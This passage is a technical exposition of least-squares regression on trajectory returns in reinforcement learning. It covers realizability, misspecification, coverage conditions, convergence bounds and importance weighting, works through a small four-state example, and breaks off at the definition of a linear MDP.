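# Realizability and misspecification in linear value-function learning: when least-squares regression on trajectory returns is consistent

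## Background: returns, action values and linear features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Many of its methods rely on estimating how much reward will follow if the program takes a certain action now and then chooses later actions in some fixed way. A table can hold an estimate for each situation and action when there are few situations, but when there are millions, the program has to generalize from the situations it has met to new ones. A simple way to do this is to describe each pair of situation and action by a short list of numbers, called features, and predict future reward as a weighted sum of them. Finding the weights is then a regression problem.

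Linear value-function learning differs from textbook regression in that the learner chooses what to regress on, either the full sum of observed rewards or a shorter sum plus an estimate of the rest. The success of the fit depends on whether the average of the chosen quantity is a weighted sum of the features.

### The decision process

The standard model is an episodic Markov decision process with $H$ steps per episode. At step $h$ the learner sees a state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$, receives a reward $r_h$ between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state whose probabilities depend only on $s_h$ and $a_h$. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state. The trajectory is the record of one episode, $(s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,s_H,a_H,r_H)$. The return from step $h$ is the sum of rewards $r_h+\dots+r_H$.

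Two functions summarize a policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define them as expected returns. The action value fixes the first action and leaves the later ones to the policy, and the state value leaves all of them to the policy:

$$q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\Big|\, s_h=s,\ a_h=a\Big],\qquad v^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,q^\pi(s,a).$$

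Splitting off the first reward gives the Bellman equation, $q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_h+v^\pi(s_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,a_h=a]$, with $v^\pi=0$ after the episode ends. For convenience, each state belongs to exactly one step, so the state determines how many steps remain. Some papers use processes with no fixed end and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma<1$. In their bounds, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$.

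The example is a process with three steps and four states. The learner starts in $s_1$, passes through $s_2$ or $s_3$, and ends in $s_4$. Rewards and transitions are deterministic. The last column gives the action values of a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Features | $q^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
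| 1 | $s_1$ | left | 1 | $s_2$ | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 1 | $s_1$ | right | 0 | $s_3$ | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 2 | $s_2$ | either | 0 | $s_4$ | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | $s_3$ | either | 1 | $s_4$ | (1, 1) | 1.5 |
| 3 | $s_4$ | left | 0 | end | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | $s_4$ | right | 1 | end | (1, 1) | 1 |

Going left at the start gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives the same reward one step later, so both first actions have the same value. Only the last choice affects the total reward. The return from $s_1$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so its mean is 1.5.

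### Linear prediction and least squares

A feature map $\varphi$ assigns to each state-action pair a vector of $d$ numbers, and the learner knows this map in advance. A linear prediction is the inner product $\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta$ of these features with a vector $\theta$ of $d$ weights. In an episodic process, each step usually has its own weight vector. At step 2 of the example, $\theta=(0.5,\,1)$ reproduces both action values exactly, $0.5$ for $s_2$ and $0.5+1=1.5$ for $s_3$.

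The learner does not know these values and has to estimate the weights from data. Suppose that it has $n$ observations at some step, each with a feature vector $\varphi_i$ and a number $y_i$, the regression target. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\varphi_i^\top\theta\big)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2\Big\}=\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i\,y_i .$$

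Least-squares regression minimizes the sum of squared differences between targets and predictions over the observed data. The small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible when the observed feature vectors do not span the feature space.

Take six episodes of the coin-tossing policy. Three pass through $s_2$ and have returns 0, 1, 1 from step 2 onward; three pass through $s_3$ and have returns 1, 1, 2. With $\lambda=0$ the formula becomes

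$$\hat\theta=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}6\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\2/3\end{pmatrix},$$

so the predictions are 0.67 for $s_2$ and 1.33 for $s_3$, against true values of 0.5 and 1.5. The error here comes entirely from the small number of coin tosses.

A learner with a simulator can choose its data points and weight them. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) run several rollouts (simulated trajectories) from each of a few selected state-action pairs, average the returns at each pair, and fit the averages with weights $\rho(s,a)$ that sum to one. The least-squares formula is otherwise the same.

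More data remove the noise but do not remove every error. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recall the usual decomposition of squared error, which for any prediction $f$ reads

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(s,a))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]-f(s,a))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a])^2\big].$$

The last term is noise in the target. If the target does not depend on $f$, neither does this term, so least squares in effect fits the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]$, the average target for a given state and action. With plenty of data and a negligible penalty, the fit approaches the linear function with the smallest average squared distance to that mean under the data distribution.

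### Realizability and misspecification

A target is realizable if its conditional mean is exactly linear in the features: some $\theta$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]=\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for every state-action pair of the step. The misspecification $\eta$ measures how far a function is from this ideal. For a function $f$ at step $h$ it is

$$\eta=\min_\theta\ \max_{(s,a)}\ \big|f(s,a)-\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta\big|,$$

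the largest gap that remains after choosing the weights that make the largest gap as small as possible.

Often the functions of interest are the action values of all policies. For these, *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) takes the largest gap over all policies and steps as well, allowing each policy its own weights. When this gap is zero, the process satisfies all-policy linear realizability. The four-state example satisfies it. If a policy goes right in $s_4$ with probability $p$, its action values at step 2 are $p$ and $1+p$, and the weights $(p,1)$ fit them. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) uses a related definition that attaches features to states alone and measures the gap for $v^\pi$. Lattimore and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for the error, while *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang,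 2026) uses $\kappa$.

If we delete the second feature from the table, $\eta$ becomes positive. Every pair then has the single feature 1, so a linear prediction is one constant per step. At step 2, the constant that best fits the values $p$ and $1+p$ is $p+0.5$, which differs from each by 0.5. The gap is also 0.5 at step 3 and zero at step 1, so $\eta=0.5$.

The maximum error over all pairs is a strict standard. As Lattimore and colleagues point out, test cases in ordinary supervised learning come from the same distribution as the training data, so a small average error is enough. A reinforcement learner uses its predictions to choose actions, and choosing the highest prediction favors pairs whose values the fit overstates, even if those pairs were rare in the data. Least squares still minimizes the average squared error. If nine episodes in ten pass through $s_2$, the single-constant fit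 for the coin-tossing policy tends to $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times1.5=0.6$, while the constant that attains $\eta$ is the midpoint, 1.0.

### Three regression targets

The simplest target for the pair $(s_h,a_h)$ is the return that followed it, also known as the Monte Carlo return:

$$y^{\text{return}}=\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t .$$

Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026) give an industrial example in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*. If a machine earns a reward of 1 for each period it runs, the return is the number of periods left before it fails. Engineers already use this number as the label when they train predictors on run-to-failure records. A return used as a training target contains no estimate that could be wrong, but the learner has to wait for the episode to finish, and the sum of many random rewards can be very noisy.

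The one-step target keeps the next reward and replaces everything after it by an estimate $\hat v$ of the value of the next state:

$$y^{\text{one-step}}=r_h+\hat v(s_{h+1}).$$

This substitution is called bootstrapping. To evaluate a fixed policy, the learner sets $\hat v(s')$ to the average of its current action-value estimates over that policy's actions. To search for the best policy, it uses the largest estimate, $\hat v(s')=\max_{a'}\hat q(s',a')$, as *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) does.

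A stopped-return target lies between these extremes. It adds up observed rewards until a chosen later state $s_\tau$ and then uses an estimate of a policy's value from that state:

$$y^{\text{stopped}}=\sum_{t=h}^{\tau-1} r_t+\hat v(s_\tau),\qquad h+1\le\tau\le H+1 .$$

Stopping at $\tau=h+1$ gives the one-step target, and stopping at $\tau=H+1$, where no rewards remain and $\hat v=0$, gives the return. The stopping point may vary between trajectories and depend on the states visited. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) let $\tau$ be random and average the target over it. Their method is more likely to stop the sum at a state where the choice of action makes a substantial difference.

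One trajectory goes right from $s_1$ to $s_3$, then to $s_4$, and ends with another right action. Its rewards are 0, 1 and 1, so the return target for the first action is $0+1+1=2$. With the estimate $\hat v(s_3)=1.33$ from the six episodes above, the one-step target is $0+1.33=1.33$. With $\hat v(s_4)=0.5$, the two-step target is $0+1+0.5=1.5$.

### How the learner gets its data

The least restrictive form of access is a simulator that the learner can reset to any state, which many papers call a generative model. The learner can query any state and action as often as it likes, and each query returns a reward and a next state. Such a simulator can be hard to provide. In *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, Yin, Hao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a simulated robot arm, where a planner that chooses positions and velocities freely will often specify a state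 in which solid objects overlap. They therefore study local access, in which the learner may return only to states it has already visited. Any simulator that can save and restore its state supports this.

In online learning, the learner plays each episode from the start state to the end, then begins another, and cannot reset to an earlier state. Ke and colleagues observe that if the start state is random and the state space is large, the learner may never see the same state twice, even if all transitions are deterministic.

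Offline reinforcement learning uses data already recorded by another policy, called the behavior policy, and allows no new interaction. The form of the data matters. Tkachuk and colleagues assume complete trajectories, while Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mainly study separate transitions drawn independently from some distribution. Each transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the distribution may include states that no policy can reach.

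These arrangements limit which targets a learner can form. A learner with separate transitions can form only one-step targets, because it cannot tell which transition came next. A learner with complete trajectories can form all three, but a return always reflects the policy that generated it. If an online learner has since changed its policy, or an offline learner wants to evaluate a policy other than the behavior policy, its returns estimate a different policy's values. A learner with a resettable simulator can return to the same state-action pair and run the policy of interest from there.

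### Coverage

Recorded data are of little use for judging actions that they do not contain. Theorists have two main ways of expressing adequate coverage. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability of a state-action pair at step $h$ in the data, and $\nu^\pi_h(s,a)$ its probability under a policy $\pi$. Concentrability is the condition that

$$C=\max_{\pi,\,h,\,(s,a)}\ \frac{\nu^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

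is finite, and preferably small. If the coin-tossing policy recorded the example, each of the four pairs at step 2 has probability 1/4, while a suitable policy reaches any one of them with certainty. The ratio is 4, no other step has a larger one, and $C=4$. In large problems the condition is demanding. Che notes that in the game of Go nearly every state-action pair is reachable under some policy, so that even perfectly uniform data would have a $C$ that grows with the number of states.

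Feature coverage requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_h}[\varphi(s,a)\varphi(s,a)^\top]$ to exceed some positive constant at each step. No combination of features is then always close to zero in the data, so the data can determine every weight. Suppose the behavior policy chooses uniformly at random in $s_1$ but always goes left at step 2. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both appear at step 2, and the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.19. But the pair ($s_3$, right) never occurs, so $C$ is infinite.

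Foster and colleagues describe feature coverage as strictly weaker than concentrability. Jiang and Xie qualify this comparison for the eigenvalue condition, which exploits linearity but also requires data in directions that the policies of interest may never use. In step 1 of the example, both actions have the vector $(1,0)$, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero whatever the data, although $C$ can be as low as 4. Here, dropping the unused feature at that step fixes the problem.

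### The question

Good coverage and many samples bring the least-squares fit close to the best linear approximation of the conditional mean. Whether that approximation is any good depends on the target. For data generated by $\pi$ after the first action, and an estimate $\hat v$ held fixed during the fit, the three conditional means are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{return}}\mid s,a]&=q^\pi(s,a),\\
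\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{one-step}}\mid s,a]&=\mathbb{E}\big[r_h+\hat v(s_{h+1})\mid s,a\big],\\
\mathbb{E}[y^{\text{stopped}}\mid s,a]&=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{\tau-1}r_t+\hat v(s_\tau)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The mean of the return depends only on the process and the policy, while the mean of a bootstrapped target also depends on the estimate $\hat v$, which changes from one fit to the next. Some assumptions, such as the linear MDP and Bellman completeness, directly constrain the mean of bootstrapped targets. In a linear MDP, expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. Under Bellman completeness, one-step targets built from linear value functions have linear means. All-policy linear realizability constrains only the true action values. The question is which of these targets have a conditional mean that is linear in the features, under which assumptions,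 and how large the error becomes when the mean is only nearly linear.

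## When regression on returns recovers the true action values

The target of regression on returns generated by $\pi$ is a fixed function, the conditional mean $q^\pi$. The large-sample limit of the least-squares formula shows when the fit converges to $q^\pi$ and what it converges to otherwise.

### The large-sample limit

Fix a step, and suppose that the $n$ observations are independent draws of a state-action pair together with the return that followed it. Dividing both factors of the least-squares formula by $n$ gives

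$$\hat\theta=\Big(\frac{\lambda}{n}I+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_i y_i\Big).$$

As $n$ grows, the penalty term vanishes and the two averages approach their expectations. The features depend only on the state and action, so $\mathbb{E}[\varphi y]=\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]\big]=\mathbb{E}[\varphi q^\pi]$. The limit is

$$\bar\theta=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi\,q^\pi],$$

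where both expectations run over the pairs in the data. The noise in the returns has dropped out. If $q^\pi=\varphi^\top\theta^*$ for some $\theta^*$, substitution gives $\bar\theta=\theta^*$.

At step 2 of the four-state example, with $s_2$ and $s_3$ equally likely under the coin-tossing policy,

$$\bar\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

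which are the true weights. Six episodes gave $(2/3,\,2/3)$.

The formula also applies when no linear function equals $q^\pi$. The limit is then the best linear fit in average squared error, and the remaining gap $q^\pi-\varphi^\top\bar\theta$ is uncorrelated with every feature. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) studies ordinary regression without assuming a linear mean, and treats $\bar\theta$ as a property of the data distribution, not as a parameter of a true model.

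Using a different solver does not change this limit. Many programs make a small update to the weights after each return instead of inverting a matrix. *Scale Invariant Monte Carlo under Linear Function Approximation with Curvature based step-size* (2021) treats such updates as stochastic gradient descent on the squared error and derives their convergence point, which is the same projection of the values onto the features, with all states weighted equally.

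### What has to hold

Four things must be true before the limit gives correct action values.

The actions after the first one must come from $\pi$. The first action can be drawn from any distribution, because $q^\pi(s,a)$ is defined for a fixed first action, and the distribution affects only how often each state-action pair appears. For example, the algorithm in *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019) draws a state from an exploration distribution, picks an action uniformly at random, and follows $\pi$ from the next state onward.

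The return must be complete. If recording stops one step early in the four-state example, the step-2 targets have means 0 and 1 instead of 0.5 and 1.5. This can happen in run-to-failure data, where a machine that engineers retire after 100 periods gets the label 100, although it might have run longer. In discounted problems with no fixed end, cutting the sum after $T$ rewards loses at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 0.05 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=50$. If the simulation instead continues with probability $\gamma$ after each reward, the undiscounted sum has the right mean, because a reward $t$ steps ahead enters it with probability $\gamma^t$.

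The function $q^\pi$ must be linear on the state-action pairs that occur in the data. Predictions for other pairs are correct only if the same linear function also equals $q^\pi$ there, and no amount of data from the original pairs can confirm that.

Finally, the data must determine the prediction. Buja and colleagues require $\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ to have full rank, which fixes every weight. A prediction at a single state-action pair requires only that the pair's feature vector be a linear combination of feature vectors in the data. At step 1 of the example, the second weight is arbitrary, but no prediction depends on it. If the step-2 data contained only $s_2$, the second weight would again be arbitrary, and the prediction for $s_3$ would depend on it. The penalty $\lambda$ would hide this problem by setting the undetermined weight to zero, and the fit would predict 0.5 for $s_3$,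 where the true value is 1.5.

Consistency can therefore mean convergence of the predictions to $q^\pi$, if all four conditions hold, or to the best linear fit under the sampling distribution, if only linearity fails. *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this distinction for regression on returns from uniformly drawn states. It splits the excess error into estimation error, the gap between the learned function and the best function the features can express, and approximation error, the gap between that best function and the true values. More trajectories reduce only the estimation error.

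### Two pairs and one feature

Take two state-action pairs with a single feature, equal to 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Let $p$ be the share of the data that comes from the first pair, and let the true values be $q_1$ and $q_2$. The limit is

$$\bar\theta=\frac{p\,q_1+2(1-p)\,q_2}{p+4(1-p)}.$$

| True values | Share of first pair | $\bar\theta$ | Predictions | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
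| 1 and 2 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 1.40 | 1.40 and 2.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 3 | 90% | 1.15 | 1.15 and 2.31 | 0.69 |

When the values are 1 and 2, the target is realizable and the fit does not depend on how often each pair is sampled. If the values are instead 1 and 3, the target is not realizable, and the fit moves toward the pair that appears more often in the data. Buja and colleagues prove more generally that, among distributions with the same conditional mean, the limit of the fit depends on how often each feature vector occurs if and only if that mean is nonlinear. Two teams could therefore evaluate the same policy with the same features and, without either making a mistake, obtain different weights because they started their episodes from different states.

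The average error can be misleading here. The 90% fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.26 and the equal-sampling fit has 0.32, each under its own sampling distribution, yet the 90% fit has the larger maximum error, 0.69. The weight $\theta=4/3$ would keep both errors at $1/3$, which is the misspecification $\eta$, so 0.69 is about twice $\eta$. A later section covers how large this factor can become in $d$ dimensions. Such errors can change decisions. Suppose that an alternative to the second pair has a known value of 2.5. The equal-sampling fit predicts 2.80 for the second pair, so choosing the higher value correctly selects that pair. The 90% fit predicts 2.31, so the same rule selects the alternative and loses 0.5 in value.

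If the data contained only the first pair, the fit would be $\theta=1$ with no visible error, but it would predict 2 for the second pair, which is worth 3. Buja and colleagues make the same point about ordinary regression, where a curved function looks straight over a narrow enough range. Adding a constant as a second feature lets the model match both values, since $-1+2\varphi$ equals 1 at the first pair and 3 at the second.

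### How fast the fit converges

The error after $n$ observations depends on the number of features and on the variance of the returns. Write $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[\varphi\varphi^\top]$ and $\|x\|_A=\sqrt{x^\top A x}$. Then $\|\hat\theta-\bar\theta\|_\Sigma^2$ is the average squared difference between the fitted predictions and their limit. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random Design Analysis of Ridge Regression*, prove that for independent data, a linear mean and no penalty,

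$$\|\hat\theta-\bar\theta\|_\Sigma^2\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2\big(d+2\sqrt{dt}+2t\big)}{n}+o(1/n)$$

with probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$. Here $\sigma^2$ is a sub-Gaussian constant, which bounds the variance of the noise and also limits how often large deviations occur. The leading behavior is $\sigma^2 d/n$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many trajectories.

If each of the $H$ rewards is between 0 and 1, the return is between 0 and $H$, so we can take $\sigma^2=H^2/4$. The variance reaches this value if a single fair coin toss decides whether all the rewards are 0 or all are 1. If the rewards are independent, the variance is at most $H/4$. For $H=20$, $d=10$ and $t=5$, the bound with $\sigma^2=100$ is about $3414/n$ and holds with probability 98%. With 10,000 trajectories, the typical error is then at most 0.58, for values that can be as large as 20.

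In this calculation $n$ is the number of episodes, because each episode contributes one observation to a given step. A learner that shares one weight vector across steps gets more rows of data from each episode, but the returns in those rows contain many of the same rewards, so treating the rows as independent would overstate the precision.

The result of Hsu and colleagues also needs a minimum sample size, $n>6\rho^2 d(\log d+t)$. Here $\rho\ge1$ compares the longest feature vector with the typical one, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. When a rare state-action pair has unusual features, $\rho$ is large, and more episodes are needed because a small sample may miss the pair. With the numbers above, the requirement is about $438\rho^2$ episodes.

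When the mean is not linear, the bound gains a second term,

$$\frac{2\big(1+\sqrt{8t}\big)^2}{n}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\varphi\,\big(q^\pi-\varphi^\top\bar\theta\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The error term due to misspecification also shrinks like $1/n$, and it is present even if the returns contain no noise. In the two-pair example with values 1 and 3 and deterministic returns, a sample of ten gives $\theta=1.40$ with five observations of each pair, and 1.32 with seven of the first and three of the second. With values 1 and 2, every nonempty sample gives exactly 1. This term and the noise term both measure the distance to $\bar\theta$. The distance from $\bar\theta$ to $q^\pi$ adds to the error, but only mildly under the sampling distribution. Lattimore and colleagues give the order of the average squared error for noiseless observations as $d/n+\eta^2$, with no factor of $d$ on the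 misspecification.

Error bars need some care for the same reason. In large samples the estimate is approximately normal, and Buja and colleagues give the variance of $\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)$ as

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\varphi^\top\bar\theta)^2\,\varphi\varphi^\top\big]\,\Sigma^{-1}.$$

Replacing the expectations with sample averages gives the "sandwich" estimate. The textbook formula, $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}$, assumes that the mean is linear and the noise variance is constant. The variance of returns is rarely constant, because outcomes are much more random from some states than from others. The two estimates can differ considerably. In a regression that Buja and colleagues ran on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the textbook ones.

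### When earlier returns influence the data

A learner that explores chooses its next state-action pair based on the returns it has already seen, so its observations are not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, list three earlier papers whose proofs are wrong because they do not account for this dependence.

Their own result needs only that each observation have the form $y_i=\varphi_i^\top\theta^*+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given all earlier data and the current features, and is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$ (the counterpart of $\sigma$). Let $V_n=\lambda I+\sum_{i\le n}\varphi_i\varphi_i^\top$ with $\lambda>0$, and let $S$ be a known bound on $\|\theta^*\|$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $n$ at once,

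$$\|\hat\theta_n-\theta^*\|_{V_n}\ \le\ R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_n)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,S .$$

The vectors that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate that is narrower in directions with more observations. The prediction error at $(s,a)$ is at most the inequality's right-hand side multiplied by $\|\varphi(s,a)\|_{V_n^{-1}}$. For a unit feature vector that appears $m$ times in the data, this multiplier is at most $1/\sqrt m$.

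The proof starts from the identity $\hat\theta_n-\theta^*=V_n^{-1}Z_n-\lambda V_n^{-1}\theta^*$, where $Z_n=\sum_{i\le n}\varepsilon_i\varphi_i$ collects the noise. The $\lambda$ term contributes at most $\sqrt\lambda\,S$, which leaves $\|Z_n\|_{V_n^{-1}}$ to bound. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), a longer paper by the same three authors, does this with a technique called the method of mixtures. Scale the noise so that $R=1$. For any fixed vector $u$, the quantity

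$$\exp\Big(u^\top Z_n-\tfrac12\sum_{i\le n}(u^\top\varphi_i)^2\Big)$$

starts at 1, and its expected value never increases as data arrive, however the learner picks the next features. Averaging over a Gaussian $u$ with covariance $I/\lambda$ preserves this property, and the integral works out to

$$\Big(\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det V_n}\Big)^{1/2}\exp\Big(\tfrac12\|Z_n\|^2_{V_n^{-1}}\Big).$$

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and rearranging gives the square-root term. Applying the argument at the first $n$ where the inequality fails extends the guarantee to all $n$ at once. The guarantee therefore still holds if the learner uses its results so far to decide when to stop.

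If no feature vector is longer than $L$, the square-root term is at most $R\sqrt{d\log((1+nL^2/\lambda)/\delta)}$. For the numbers used above, with $L=\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.02$, this is about 115 at $n=10{,}000$, before adding $\sqrt\lambda\,S$. That is roughly twice the bound for independent data, which is about 58 on the same scale.

The loss of accuracy can be greater for a single weight. *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a lower bound by Khamaru and colleagues. With independent data, least squares estimates one weight with a scaled squared error of $\sigma^2$, whatever the dimension. If the collection rule can be arbitrary, there is a rule under which every estimator has an error of order $d\sigma^2\log n$, so the typical error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The estimate may also fail to be approximately normal, in which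 case sandwich error bars do not apply. Lin and colleagues show that if past data influence only $k$ coordinates of the feature vector and the others are independent draws, the factor $d$ falls to $k$, under regularity conditions and with centered data where necessary.

The learner may use past returns to decide which pair to try, but it still may not use a return to decide whether to keep that same observation. In the four-state example, total rewards of 1 and 2 are equally likely from $s_1$ under the coin-tossing policy, whichever action comes first, so both action values there are 1.5. A learner that kept only the episodes with a total of 2 would estimate 2. The mean must also still be exactly linear. With true values 1 and 3 in the two-pair example, no $\theta^*$ exists for the ellipsoid to contain, and if the learner gradually shifts from sampling both pairs equally to sampling the first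 90% of the time, the limit of its estimate moves from 1.40 toward 1.15.

### Returns recorded under another policy

The zero-mean condition on the noise also fails if the later actions come from a policy $b$ other than $\pi$. The regression then converges to the best fit of $q^b$. In the four-state example, suppose the data come from the coin-tossing policy, but $\pi$ always goes right. At step 2 the fitted weights approach $(0.5,\,1)$ instead of the correct $(1,\,1)$, so both predictions end up too low by 0.5. More data only bring the estimates closer to these wrong values. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the error either, because $q^b$ is perfectly linear.

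Mixing data from several policies can also make the mean returns nonlinear in the features. In the earlier example, the two pairs have features 1 and 2. If their values are 1 and 2 under policy A, and 2 and 4 under policy B, each policy's values are exactly linear, with weight 1 for A and weight 2 for B. But if all the observations of the first pair come from A and all those of the second come from B, the mean returns are 1 and 4, which no single weight can fit. An online learner that improves its policy between episodes can easily produce such data.

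### The price of importance weighting

In principle, a learner can correct the returns by reweighting them. Importance sampling multiplies each return by the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the later actions:

$$w=\prod_{t=h+1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_b\Big[w\sum_{t=h}^{H}r_t\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big]=q^\pi(s,a).$$

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the learner needs only the action probabilities. The identity requires $b$ to give positive probability to every action that $\pi$ might take. The weighted returns then have the right conditional mean, so regression on them converges to the right limit.

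The difficulty is the variance of the importance weight. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behavior policy picks either action with probability 1/2 and the target policy is deterministic. Each later step on which the two policies' actions agree doubles the weight, and a single disagreement makes it zero. After 20 such steps the weight is $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ with probability $2^{-20}$, and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1, as it should be, but its variance is $2^{20}-1$. In a million trajectories, there is a 39% chance that none matches the target policy on all 20 steps, in which case the estimate is exactly 0.

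This variance replaces $\sigma^2$ in the rate $\sigma^2d/n$. If the return is 10 whenever all 20 actions match, the weighted target has a variance of about $2^{20}\times100$, and reaching an average squared error of 1 with ten features takes about a billion trajectories. Unweighted returns from the target policy have a variance of at most 100, so they would need at most about a thousand trajectories.

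More generally, if no single ratio exceeds $C_A$, Jiang and Xie's error bound for a policy's value grows like $\sqrt{(C_A)^H/n}$. This growth is harmless when the two policies nearly agree: ratios of at most 1.05 over 20 steps give a weight of at most about 2.65. When the policies differ more, the variance itself can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a lower bound that shows this under some additional assumptions. Refinements such as dividing by the sum of the weights help in practice, but according to Jiang and Xie, the sample requirements remain similar.

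A natural way to try to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot affect it. In the one-state example, the early rewards then have small weights, but the last one still has a weight of $2^{20}$. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this per-decision weighting does not always reduce the variance for finite horizons. They give sufficient conditions under which it does, and other conditions under which its variance grows polynomially with the horizon while the variance of ordinary weighting grows exponentially.

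*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product. It weights individual state-action pairs by how much more often the target policy visits them than the behavior policy does. In the one-state example, both policies are always in the same state, so the weight is 2 or 0 regardless of episode length. In larger problems, these visitation ratios depend on transition probabilities that the learner usually does not know, so it has to estimate the ratios from the same data. The method helps because many action sequences pass through the same states, an overlap that one-step targets also use but weights on whole trajectories do not.

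## Which value functions must be linear, and what each assumption makes possible

Regression on returns from a policy $\pi$ requires only that $q^\pi$ be linear. That is enough to evaluate $\pi$, but a learner that then improves its policy must fit the new policy's value function, which may not be linear. Theorists therefore work with several stronger assumptions.

| Assumption | What must be linear in the features |
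|---|---|
| One-policy realizability | $q^\pi$ for the policy under evaluation |
| Linear $q^*$ | $q^*(s,a)$, the highest action value that any policy attains |
| All-policy linear realizability | $q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ |
| Bellman completeness | the mean one-step target built from any linear function |
| Linear MDP | expected rewards and all transition probabilities |

Written out, Bellman completeness requires that for every weight vector $\theta$ at step $h+1$ there be a vector $\theta'$ at step $h$ with

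$$\varphi(s,a)^\top\theta'=\mathbb{E}\Big[r_h+\max_{a'}\varphi(s_{h+1},a')^\top\theta\,\Big|\,s_h=s,\,a_h=a\Big]\quad\text{for all }(s,a).$$

All-policy realizability implies that $q^*$ is linear, because $q^*$ is the action-value function of an optimal policy. Completeness also implies that $q^*$ is linear, by backward induction. At the last step, $q^*$ is the expected reward, which is linear because it is the mean one-step target for $\theta=0$. At each earlier step, $q^*$ is the mean one-step target built from the next step's linear $q^*$, so it is also linear.

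### Why a linear MDP satisfies both conditions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, define a linear MDP by a weight vector $w$ and a vector $\mu(s')$ of $d$ numbers for each next state, such that at every step

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=\varphi(s,a)^\top w,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\varphi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

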